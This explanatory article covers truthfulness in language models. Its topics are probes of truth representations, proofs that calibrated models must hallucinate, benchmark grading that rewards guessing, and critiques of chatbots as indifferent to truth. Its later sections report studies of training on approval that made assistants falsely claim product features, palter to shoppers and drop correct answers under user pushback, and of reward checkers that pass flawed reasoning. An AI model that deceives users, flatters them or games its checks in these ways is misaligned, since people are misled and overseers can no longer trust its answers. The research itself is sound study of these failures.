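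They therefore require that the model use a representation before it counts as a belief. A later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), sets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Existing truth directions are fairly accurate for simple facts, but their failures on arithmetic and unfamiliar wording count against uniformity. Some evidence of use comes from the experiments that changed models' answers by moving their activations. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) also found that probe readings help predict whether a model will take back a wrong answer. The paper suggests that the probes detect what the model treats as true, which can differ from what is true.

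Other researchers study only a model's outputs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single degree of belief from these outputs and check whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, it predicts them well enough that Smolin and Wilder consider "belief" a useful description. This standard concerns only prediction, so a model could meet it while believing many myths.

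A more basic problem is that a model may have learned nothing about whether a statement is true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of Bissau, a city that may not have appeared in a model's training data. A probe that can only output "true" or "false" will still label statements about the city, so the paper argues for a third category, "neither".

### How a model can represent a statement as false and still write it

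Timing is part of the explanation. Probes usually read activations at the end of a statement, because the network can't evaluate a statement until it is complete. A base model given "The city of Paris is not in" has to choose the next word before that point. If it picks "France" because "Paris" and "France" often appear together, the activations that mark the sentence as false may form only after the model has produced the word.

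A model can also represent the right answer internally and output another. In the arithmetic experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained probes to read both possible answers from the model just before it wrote one. The probes found the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79%, whichever kind of writer the model was imitating. Probes for an unrelated operation did much worse. The model seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that suited the writer, which is what the loss rewards.

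Role-play in large models looks similar. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a Llama model to play historical figures, and it stated the figures' false beliefs fluently. But when they asked whether it was sure, it defended those beliefs only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements from the same period. It often took the claim back while staying in character. More intensive character training raised the 14% to 62% and moved the claims further towards the true side of the probe's scale, so training can weaken the separation between playing a role and representing the facts.

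Sometimes a model errs without playing a role, because the information doesn't reach its answer. In several of the base models that Laubrock tested, a probe could distinguish true negated statements from false ones, but the model didn't use this information when it judged the statements itself. Post-training fixed this. By the middle layers, the change was mostly in the activations for the tokens after the statement, which carry information from the statement to the answer.

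Post-training can also weaken the connection between what a model represents internally and what it says. When Laubrock asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers often rated the human texts as more likely to be AI-written. On average, the post-trained models' answers ranked the texts less accurately than the base models' answers did.

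## Why an accurate model of text still states falsehoods

Some falsehoods arise because the corpus lacks the relevant fact. If no text gives a little-known clerk's birthday, a base model can't learn it, but will usually still continue "The clerk was born on" with a date. A wrong date is a hallucination, a plausible false statement that a model produces. The model didn't copy this error from the corpus or fail to use a date that the network represents.

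Chat models also state falsehoods. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave dates in January, June and July, but his birthday is in autumn.

Next-token training favours a base model that guesses facts it hasn't learned, even if every text in the corpus is true. Suppose the corpus nearly always follows "was born on" with a date, and treat each date as a single token. For a person who isn't in the corpus, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of 5.90 nats. A model that gives 99% of its probability to "a date I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the dates has a loss of 10.5 nats whenever the text gives a date. Training therefore favours the even spread, and a date sampled from it is wrong 364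 times out of 365.

### Calibration and accuracy

How often a base model has to make such errors depends on its calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. A forecaster who is always right, giving 100% for every wet day and 0% for every dry one, is also calibrated.

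Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A model that gets 90% of questions right but is always certain is accurate but badly calibrated. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates is calibrated, because each date is right about once in 365 times, but it is almost never accurate. A user who sees only the sampled date can't tell that the model gave it a probability of 0.3%.

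### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, since a model can learn the rule from other examples. A particular person's choice of lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary, because there is no rule for working it out if the training texts don't mention it.

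Even a very large corpus leaves out many arbitrary facts, and a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many. If we remove one birthday statement from the corpus at random, the chance that the rest of the corpus doesn't mention that birthday is the share of birthday statements whose fact appears exactly once. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. The chance is almost the same for a new statement from the same source. So if 20% of the birthday statements are about birthdays that appear once, about 20% of new ones will be about birthdays that the corpus doesn't contain.

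A model that predicts new text well has to give these missing birthdays about 20% of its probability. But its training data doesn't include the right date for any of these people, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

Kalai and Vempala turned this reasoning into a lower bound on the hallucination rate. Their bound applies to a model that is trained on a corpus with no false statements and generates statements without a prompt. The 2025 paper extends the bound to models that answer prompts and to training texts that include "I don't know".

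### Producing statements and judging them

Kalai and colleagues derive the newer bound from a link between producing true statements and recognising them. They imagine a test in which half the statements come from the source of the training texts, and are therefore valid, and the other half are errors drawn at random from all the plausible ones. A language model can take this test by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. For a model without prompts, they prove that

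error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration.

The proof covers the two mistakes the model can make on the test. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears there.

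If the model rejects a true statement, it has given a low probability to something people write. A calibrated model puts about as much of its total probability on such low-probability statements as real text does. The true statements among them account for little of this, because there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be on false statements.

Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can tell valid spellings from errors, and the lower bound on its error rate is close to zero. For birthdays that appear nowhere in the corpus, the model can hardly do better than chance at telling correct dates from incorrect ones, so the bound is close to 100%.

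### The bound for birthdays

For arbitrary facts, the result becomes

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- s is the singleton rate, counting only examples that give an answer and not those that say "I don't know".
- W is the number of wrong answers to each question, or the smallest such number if it varies. For birthdays it is 364. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know".
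- N is the number of training examples. The term that contains it allows for luck in which facts the corpus happens to include, and makes the bound hold with a probability of at least 99%.
- δ is the model's miscalibration.

Suppose the singleton rate is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, so δ is zero.

| Term | 100 million examples | 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
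| Valid responses, 2/364 | −0.5% | −0.5% |
| Sampling term | −1.5% | −11.8% |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest possible error rate | 18.0% | 7.7% |

The figure for one million examples is lower only because the theorem guarantees less when there is less data. It doesn't mean that models with less data make fewer errors. With 100,000 examples, the sampling term exceeds 30% and the theorem guarantees nothing.

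Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate close to the lower bound. Its error rate is at most s − s/(W + 1) + 13/√N, where the second term accounts for lucky guesses. With 100 million examples this limit is 20.1%, so the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is between 18.0% and 20.1%.

The simplified setting assumes that each answer is equally likely in advance and unrelated to the others, which is nearly true of birthdays but much less true of people's professions. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

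### Why lowering the loss produces calibration

The bound is useful only if δ is small. The model assigns some statements a probability above 1/|E|, and δ is the difference between those statements' share of real text and their share of the model's own output. A model that exactly minimised cross-entropy loss would be perfectly calibrated, because the loss is a proper scoring rule. Real models don't reach that minimum, but a small δ is a much weaker condition than perfect calibration.

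Suppose these statements make up 40% of real text but only 30% of the model's output. Multiplying their probabilities by 1.56, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, raises the 30% to 40% and lowers the average loss by 0.02 nats per statement. Kalai and colleagues show that the loss initially changes at a rate of exactly δ under such a rescaling, so a simple adjustment can always improve a model with a large δ. Training should find that adjustment if the network is flexible enough to make it. This is a good reason to expect a small δ, but it doesn't prove that any particular model has one.

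A small δ is also easy to achieve. A model that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero without having learned anything.

### Errors the theorem doesn't cover

A system can avoid these hallucinations by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a database of answers and a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" for any other question. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

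This fits the theorem because such a system isn't calibrated in the sense the proof requires. Suppose a model has memorised every birthday in the corpus from the example and outputs "I don't know" for everyone else. In real text, about 20% of the birthday statements give dates that this model would never produce, so its δ is about 20%. Subtracting this from the singleton rate leaves a bound of zero. The model makes no errors, but it predicts text poorly, and next-token training would push it away from this behaviour.

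The theorem also gives no bound for facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, because their singleton rate is zero. It gives no bound for rules that a model can learn, either. Models still make mistakes about both, for other reasons. In ten attempts to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. The tokenizer cuts the word into pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE", so the model doesn't receive it letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

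Invented references to books and articles are harder to explain. Most publications are mentioned in several places, such as an author's web page and other people's bibliographies, so Kalai and Vempala expected few to appear only once in the training data and saw no statistical reason why models must invent them. They suggest that networks may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. If so, a larger network or a search tool could fix the problem without making the model less calibrated.

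### Can enough data make hallucinations negligible?

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that, with enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily small. They are replying to a different argument for inevitability, from the theory of computation, which shows that for some possible set of right answers, every language model errs on infinitely many inputs.

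Both results can be true, because an infinite set of inputs can have a very small total probability. Suppose someone picks 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are greater than 20, but the chance of picking one of them is about one in a million.

The proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty answer to any other question. The proof relies on three assumptions. Users' questions must come from the same distribution as the training questions. The training answers must all be acceptable, although Suzuki and colleagues say it would be enough for the most common answer to each question to be acceptable. And there must be enough data to include nearly every question users are likely to ask.

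The last assumption is by far the least realistic, because the amount of data required grows exponentially with the length of the questions. For questions of up to 20 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, Suzuki and colleagues' formula requires more than 10^30 examples, while the K2-Horizon corpus has about 2 × 10^13 tokens. They don't claim that real models need this much data. They assume nothing about the structure of language, and they prove that without such assumptions no method can avoid the exponential growth.

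Suzuki and colleagues' reply works against the argument from computation, but it doesn't refute the singleton bound. When the training data contain nearly every question that users ask, few facts are missing, so the bound also allows a very low error rate. Suzuki and colleagues misread Kalai and Vempala's result when they dismiss it as concerning cases where the training data and the real world have different distributions. Kalai and Vempala draw both from the same distribution and assume that every training statement is true.

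Collecting more text probably would not remove the problem either, because new text brings new facts that appear only once, such as those in obituaries and town meeting minutes. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays about constant as the dataset grows.

### Measurements of calibration

The best-known evidence that base models are calibrated comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, and both Kalai papers on the bound reproduce that evidence. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched how often it was right. After reinforcement learning, they matched much less well.

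Choosing between A, B, C and D takes only one token, so it is an easy case for a system that predicts tokens. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are also calibrated about the meaning of longer answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia, difficult factual questions and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

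Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this in much the same way as Kalai and colleagues explain a small δ. If a model gives its top answers a 70% probability on questions that it gets right 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by making those answers slightly less likely. To do this, it has to estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer, but it doesn't have to determine whether the answer is right.

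This explains why written reasoning worsened calibration. On mathematics problems, a model often can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps. Base models that reasoned in writing were underconfident on these problems. On school-level ones, their most common answer was almost always right, but too few of the 50 attempts gave that answer.

These results come mostly from questions about things that texts get right, so they don't show that a base model's confidence is a reliable guide to the truth on every subject. A model that gives the goldfish myth a probability of 0.7 is calibrated about what people write, but it would be confidently wrong on a set of such myths.

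Post-training often makes models overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The study grouped answers with similar confidence and measured calibration error as the average gap between the confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, so a perfectly calibrated model would score zero.

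| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2% | 42.1% |
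| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3% | 24.5% |

Every model became more accurate and less calibrated. On average, the training added 13.1 percentage points to the calibration error, and the chat format added another 2.7. The models were also more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when the user supplied the same answer.

It is less clear which part of post-training is responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and one trained on example dialogues were better calibrated than a third, which had also been trained with Direct Preference Optimization. This method uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour the better-rated one. The result fits their theory, because training on dialogues still uses the cross-entropy loss and preference training doesn't. But *Calibrated Language Models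 and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that models were clearly overconfident after instruction tuning (training on example requests and answers), whichever dataset the developers had used. Preference training is therefore probably not the only cause.

This overconfidence is the opposite of what would prevent hallucinations. The theorem implies that a model without these errors must be miscalibrated, but it doesn't imply that every kind of miscalibration reduces them. Answering "I don't know" instead of guessing is miscalibration that helps, because it removes guesses rather than raising the model's confidence in them.

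### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training teaches models to admit ignorance to some extent, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an admission of ignorance. Someone who guesses 365 unknown birthdays can expect to get about one point and lose none for the roughly 364 wrong answers.

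"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) examines ten tests that influential rankings use or developers often report. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

The effect on rankings can be large. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions.

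| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that only right answers counted and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, with 21.8% against 20.2%. Its lower score in the first test was due more to caution than to a lack of knowledge.

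"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, then a model gains on average by answering only if its chance of being right is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points.

Penalties also change which improvements raise a model's score. The researchers had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts differed.

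| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Score with a 1-point penalty, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The check reduced every model's errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Stating the penalty for wrong answers wasn't enough to make the models cautious. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, with the penalty stated in the question, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

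These experiments show that accuracy scores favour guessing. They don't measure how much of today's hallucination results from developers pursuing such scores, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy, so developers don't always pursue the highest score.

### Grading and hallucination rates in 2026

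Some evaluators have begun to count wrong answers separately. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score", which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, reports calibration error beside accuracy, though accuracy remains its main score. Artificial Analysis publishes a hallucination rate for its AA-Omniscience test.

These seem to be exceptions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026) says that developers still generally don't measure calibration. It also says that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", but it cites the 2025 paper for this, so the claim isn't new evidence about how tests are graded now.

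Hallucination rates depend heavily on which questions are asked and which of them count towards the total. In the SimpleQA runs from February 2026, the four models without the check gave wrong answers to 28% to 47% of all questions. According to the website Live in the Future, the rates on AA-Omniscience in May 2026 were 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, but these are shares of only the questions that each model failed to answer correctly. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, so its 86% corresponds to wrong answers on about 37% of the whole test. Both tests use questions that are hard to answer from memory, so the rates in everyday use are probably much lower.

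## The charge of indifference to truth, and what later training changes

Some philosophers think a chatbot's true and false statements should both be called "bullshit", because the same process produces them and the chatbot doesn't try to get things right. They find the word "hallucination" misleading because it suggests a system that tries to perceive the world and sometimes fails.

### Frankfurt's definition and ChatGPT

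In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech made without regard for truth. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter, such as a student discussing a book he hasn't read, doesn't care whether what he says is true. Some of it may therefore be true. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt adds that the bullshitter always deceives us about his "enterprise". He seems to be informing us, but he is doing something else.

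Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to chatbots in a 2024 article, also called *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They first split the definition, because some of Frankfurt's own examples involve no such pretence. In one, Fania Pascal told the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like "a dog that has just been run over". She was presumably not trying to mislead him about how much she knew about such dogs. The article calls indifference to truth "soft" bullshit when there is no such pretence, and "hard" bullshit when the speaker also intends to mislead people about his aims.

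"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, and so produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to write text that people can't distinguish from human writing. The paper accepts that true sentences are often the most likely ones, which could make a chatbot more accurate than chance. But it replies that good bullshit often contains some truth too, which helps make it convincing.

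"ChatGPT is bullshit" makes the charge of hard bullshit more tentatively. It argues that the process that produced ChatGPT resembles artificial selection, which some philosophers think can give a thing functions similar to intentions. ChatGPT's function would then be to pass as a normal conversation partner, which misleads people about what it is. The paper acknowledges that this argument depends on controversial views about the mind.

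### Stochastic parrots

An earlier criticism concerns meaning. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, describe a language model as a system for "stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". ("Stochastic" means random.) Their argument has four main premises:

1. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings.
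2. A language model's training data contain only the forms.
3. The data never include sharing thoughts with a listener, so the model's text can't come from an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind.
4. People see meaning in fluent text because they automatically imagine an author behind it.

They also cite experiments showing that earlier models such as BERT had done well on tests of language understanding by exploiting accidental cues in the questions.

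The fourth premise is convincing, and it helps explain why people believe errors that are fluently written. The third premise combines several claims, and researchers have since tested one of them. GPT-3.5 identified a renamed city from distances and directions, so text alone can at least sometimes teach a network more than which words occur together.

In a later question-and-answer page on *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender explains the phrase "stochastic parrot" as one attempt to make vivid what language models do when people use them to synthesise text, and denies ever having said that "AI is a stochastic parrot".

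Evidence against the parrot argument doesn't refute Hicks, Humphries and Slater. Frankfurt's bullshitter understands his words but doesn't care whether they are true, and a system could likewise represent the meaning of a sentence and still be indifferent to its truth.

### From the training objective to the system's aims

The second half of the dilemma relies on an inference from what training rewards to what the finished system aims at. This inference is weak because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, a trained system's goals can differ from the purpose of its training. But that gives no reason to think that the system does aim at truth.

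The first half of the argument is too broad, because it also covers the program that answers only from a database of checked facts. That program has no intention to convey truths, so its answers would be soft bullshit even though they are all correct. Hicks, Humphries and Slater exclude rocks from the charge because ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertions, but so does the database program. If indifference only means having no intentions, it has no bearing on whether we can rely on the answers.

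Another problem is their claim that ChatGPT is designed to produce convincing text. The next-token loss doesn't involve a reader who could be convinced. It rewards assigning a high probability to a clumsy, implausible sentence if that sentence comes next in the document. Their description fits training on human approval much better, but they describe ChatGPT as learning from feedback on whether it predicts the next word correctly.

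Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, replies that language models can bullshit but don't have to. On this account, a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first checking whether the answer is true, and suitable guardrails can prevent this. Whether the charge is fair then depends on how the particular system works, just as it depends on the individual when the speaker is human.

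This criterion is more useful because we can investigate whether a system checks its answers. A base model with ordinary sampling has no separate checking step, even though its activations often distinguish true statements from false ones. A system that looks up a claim before repeating it does have such a step. Hicks, Humphries and Slater doubt that such additions help much, noting that ChatGPT still regularly made mistakes when connected to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha. But their evidence is from 2023, and a system that checks its answers unreliably is still different from one that has no regard for them.

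### How human approval becomes a reward

Developers train most chatbots partly on human approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses with a high predicted reward.

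The reward model gives each response a score r, usually fitted so that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose a user has stated a wrong opinion, and raters prefer a response that agrees with it to one that corrects it 60% of the time. The formula then scores the agreeing response 0.41 higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

Reinforcement learning can turn this slight preference into a strong one. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the model that best balances reward and penalty has

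new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

With β = 0.1, a model that originally gave the two responses equal probability would agree with the user about 98% of the time after training. The calculation is the same as for sampling at a temperature of 0.1, except that the majority is among raters rather than sources. Real training only approximates this ideal result.

If the raters had checked the facts and preferred the correction 60% of the time, the same training would have produced a model that corrects the user 98% of the time. Shapira and Benade similarly found that whether preference training increases sycophancy depends on the bias in the comparisons, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations. Training on approval therefore favours truth where raters can recognise it and care about it, and otherwise favours whatever pleases or persuades them.

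### Measuring indifference in a simulated shop

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case in which the truth would disappoint the user. In a simulated marketplace, AI assistants helped shoppers choose between products. Shoppers could see only the prices and had to ask about everything else. The researchers varied the assistant's information about whether the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted. They compared small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

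| Assistant's information about the feature | Claimed it was present, before RLHF | Claimed it was present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These false claims could come from confusion about the facts or from indifference to them. To separate the two, Liang and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and treated the probability p that it gave to a statement as its belief. They then recorded whether the model claimed the statement was true (y = 1) or false (y = 0) when talking to the shopper. Their Bullshit Index is

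BI = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

The index is near 0 both for an honest model, whose claims follow its beliefs, and for a systematic liar, whose claims are the reverse of its beliefs. It is near 1 only if claims and beliefs are unrelated. This closely matches Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit.

RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. However, errors in measuring beliefs also weaken the correlation, so part of any score may be noise.

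Training also made the assistants palter more, which means they more often used true statements to mislead. For example, an assistant might praise an investment fund's past returns and leave out its high risks. Paltering rose by 57.8%, and its estimated harm to shoppers' decisions nearly doubled. A test such as TruthfulQA, which penalises only false assertions, could miss this. However, another language model identified the cases, and the people who checked its labels often disagreed about what counted as paltering.

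The experiment shows what training on approval can reward when raters can't check an answer and must rate it before finding out whether it's true. It doesn't show how common this effect is in commercial chatbots, whose developers use other data and also train for honesty. On a more varied set of 2,400 scenarios, the same kind of training raised the four types of misleading language by only about 8% to 10%.

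### Where sycophancy comes from

People usually attribute sycophancy to training on approval. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested this by measuring sycophancy in 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants. They found two behaviours with different origins.

The first test measured how much a model's preference for its own answer fell when a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" was put in front of a multiple-choice question. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.1. The right answer's lead over B, in natural logarithms, is ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08. If the sentence changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.4, the lead falls by 1.86 to 0.22, although the model's answer stays the same.

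Measured this way, every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues checked ten such comparisons on four datasets, and the base model and its finished version agreed in 196 of 200 cases. Text prediction should produce this pattern, because a professor's statement in a document is some evidence of what text will follow. But much of the effect had nothing to do with trust, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

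Finished models changed their answers less often in this test, but mainly because their original answers started with leads two to twenty times larger. Counting only changed answers would make them look more resistant to influence than they are.

In the second test, held in conversation, the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers. The post-trained models dropped more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user suggested a particular wrong answer instead, the post-trained models adopted it in 61% to 100% of cases. The same suggestion placed before the question had changed only 12% to 52% of their answers.

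Several models abandoned their answers almost regardless of how confident they had been. OLMo-2 abandoned all of its most confident answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a system weighing the evidence would need more to abandon an answer it was confident in. Qwen2.5 was an exception, abandoning only about a quarter of its most confident answers.

Training on approval can't be the whole explanation for this. In the Tülu 3 family, the tendency to give way was strongest after training on example dialogues, which uses the same next-token loss as pretraining. Training on preferences then reduced it, but in OLMo-2 the tendency grew at every stage. The study couldn't identify which part of the training data was responsible. It covered mostly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which had to answer with a single letter and without reasoning first. Other researchers have found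 that some smaller base models give way about half the time.

### Rewards that depend on a check

Post-training can also use verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks the answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the training loop. The model generates several solutions to a problem, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is right, or if the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely, with the aim of maximising the average reward. The process then repeats with the updated model.

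A common version, GRPO, compares each solution with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. Two reach the right answer, 2x + 15, and six apply the same false rule and get 2x + 5. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right solutions have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training therefore pushes the model away from 2x + 5, even though it gave that answer most often.

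If six of eight solutions in a corpus used the false rule, next-token training would push the model towards that rule. Verifiable rewards don't depend on how many people make the mistake or how the solution is worded. A correct proof in a style nobody has used gets the same reward as one copied from a textbook.

The reward still depends on truth only through the checker. If the answer key contains 2x + 5, training will favour the false rule. Tests of a program cover only some of its possible inputs, so a faulty program can pass them. A checker that grades only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Yue and colleagues read a trained model's solutions to the six hardest problems it had solved in one mathematics competition. For two of the problems, none of the solutions with the right answer had clearly valid reasoning.

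*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, recommends making a task verifiable whenever possible. A program that checks answers gives the same answer the same score every time, while a model can learn to exploit the mistakes of a reward model trained on human preferences. Such checks exist mainly for mathematics and code. Forecasts can also be checked once the outcome is known. For factual questions, a program can compare an answer with a stored one, but somebody has to make sure that the stored answer is true.

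The guide says that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked like this, so developers still use learned reward models for it. The same seems true of much of what people ask chatbots, such as how to interpret a poem or whether to change careers. A program also can't verify a claim about a little-known historical event from the text alone.

### Does this training add abilities?

If verifiable rewards only make a model produce correct solutions more often, those solutions must already have been available after next-token training. Researchers disagree about whether this is so. The evidence mostly uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability q each time,

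pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models when given a single attempt, but that the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. The base models also already gave a fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base model and are limited by it. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger model, improved results for any number of attempts.

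High values of k make lucky guesses more likely. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would solve about 23% of its problems. But the pattern was similar for code, where passing every test by luck is almost impossible. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it could solve, and found valid reasoning for 24 of 25.

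One explanation is that the usual training can't learn from problems the model never solves. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore selected a few problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these problems and then resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models, while ordinary training had lowered it by 0.5 points.

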